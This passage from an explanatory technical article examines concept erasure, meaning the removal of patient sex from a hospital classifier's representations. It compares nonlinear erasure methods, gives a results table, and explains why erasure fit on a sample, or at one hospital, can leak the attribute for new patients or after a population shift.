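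For the four kinds of patient, such a projection could delete x₂. Women and men would then be at 1 or −1 equally often, so no reader could tell them apart. The hospital could still detect effusion but not pneumonia.

Every perfect eraser loses at least this much information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a perfectly erased representation can keep no more information about the original than the attribute leaves undetermined. The four equally common kinds of patient carry two bits of information. Knowing the sex narrows them to two kinds, so the hospital can keep at most one bit, and deleting x₂ keeps exactly that much. The proof assumes a finite number of possible representations, none shared by the two groups. With real data, an eraser may not be able to reach the limit.

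### What nonlinear erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between representation and attribute. They tested it on the biographies and on two tasks with tweets, where the attribute was race inferred from dialect. The best earlier method left nonlinear attackers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the task and on whether they had fine-tuned BERT. Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance.

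*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* presents a simpler method that lost less accuracy than Obliviator. An encoder turns x into an erased representation, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from that representation and the attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the erased representation doesn't have to contain it. Training penalises poor reconstruction and any dependence between the erased representation and the attribute. The table compares the two methods on the biographies at similar levels of erasure. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without profession labels. The newer method doesn't use these labels.

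| Language model | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession, newer method | Accuracy for profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Chance is about 56 per cent, so the LLaMA representations in this comparison still revealed some gender information.

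The newer method comes with a proof that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together hide the attribute from every reader and preserve as much information as possible, but training may achieve neither condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute. This assumption fails when the attribute is associated with the task label.

Even when the proof applies, erasure can reduce accuracy on a particular task. For the four kinds of patient, the encoder could output x₁ alone. A decoder given the patient's sex can recover x₂ exactly, by copying x₁ for women and reversing its sign for men, but a classifier without the patient's sex cannot use x₁ to predict pneumonia. The hospital should test every task it cares about after erasure rather than rely on the reconstruction error.

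The sample used for fitting also matters. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African American English among happy and sad tweets and found that Obliviator lost more accuracy as the imbalance grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of the dependence. The imbalance also correlates the task label with the attribute, so removing the attribute would have lowered accuracy somewhat even with an exact estimate.

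Akbari and colleagues sensibly report results for the best of several nonlinear attackers, but low attack accuracy is still weaker evidence than a proof.

### New patients from the same hospital

LEACE estimates its averages and covariances from a sample, and, as He and colleagues note, its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to people outside that sample. How badly it fails for them depends on the ratio of entries in the representation to labelled patients.

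Take round clouds with a true separation D, and let N = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) be the squared length of the sampling error in the estimated direction, as before. Deleting the estimated direction leaves the part of Δ at right angles to it, which has a length of about

$$D_{\text{left}}=D\sqrt{\frac{N}{D^2+N}}$$

For large samples this is close to √N, so doubling the number of entries does as much harm as halving the number of patients. The table uses the hospital's 1,024 entries and a separation of 2, which allows an AUROC of 0.92 before erasure.

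| Patients per group | Separation left | Best linear reader's AUROC on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The gap appears only in held-out patients. An audit on the patients used to fit the eraser would find no gap in any row, even the first, where the eraser has done almost nothing.

The last column applies to an attacker with unlimited labelled data. An attacker with few labelled patients faces the same estimation problem and would do worse. A task classifier may also make little use of the remaining information about sex, unless the task label is associated with sex.

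### A new hospital or a changed population

Even a perfect estimate of Δ describes only the population it was measured in. Suppose that at one hospital Δ is (2, 0) and the classifier has weights (0, 1), so men and women have the same average score. At a second hospital, staff use a portable X-ray machine for 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, and using it raises x₂ by 1. Women's average x₂ is then 0.4 higher than men's, so Δ is (2, 0.4). With the same network and weights, the classifier has an AUROC for sex of about 0.60 there.

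The second hospital can find this leak by comparing women's and men's average scores among its own patients. The standardised gap here is about 0.37, and its standard error with 400 women and 400 men is 0.07. A new machine is therefore another reason to repeat the check.

A supplier with data from several hospitals can make the weights orthogonal to each hospital's Δ. Each hospital whose direction differs from the others removes one more dimension from the space of possible weights. In the two-entry example, a second hospital would leave no usable classifier, but a representation with 1,024 entries can accommodate many hospitals. The supplier still needs enough labelled patients from each hospital to estimate its Δ.

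Pooling the hospitals and removing one overall direction can leave scores that still reveal sex within each hospital. Suppose women score 0.4 higher than men on average at one hospital and 0.4 lower at another of the same size and make-up. The pooled averages for women and men are then equal, but a recipient who knows which hospital sent each file can still use the scores to guess sex. The auditor should therefore report the gap for each hospital separately.
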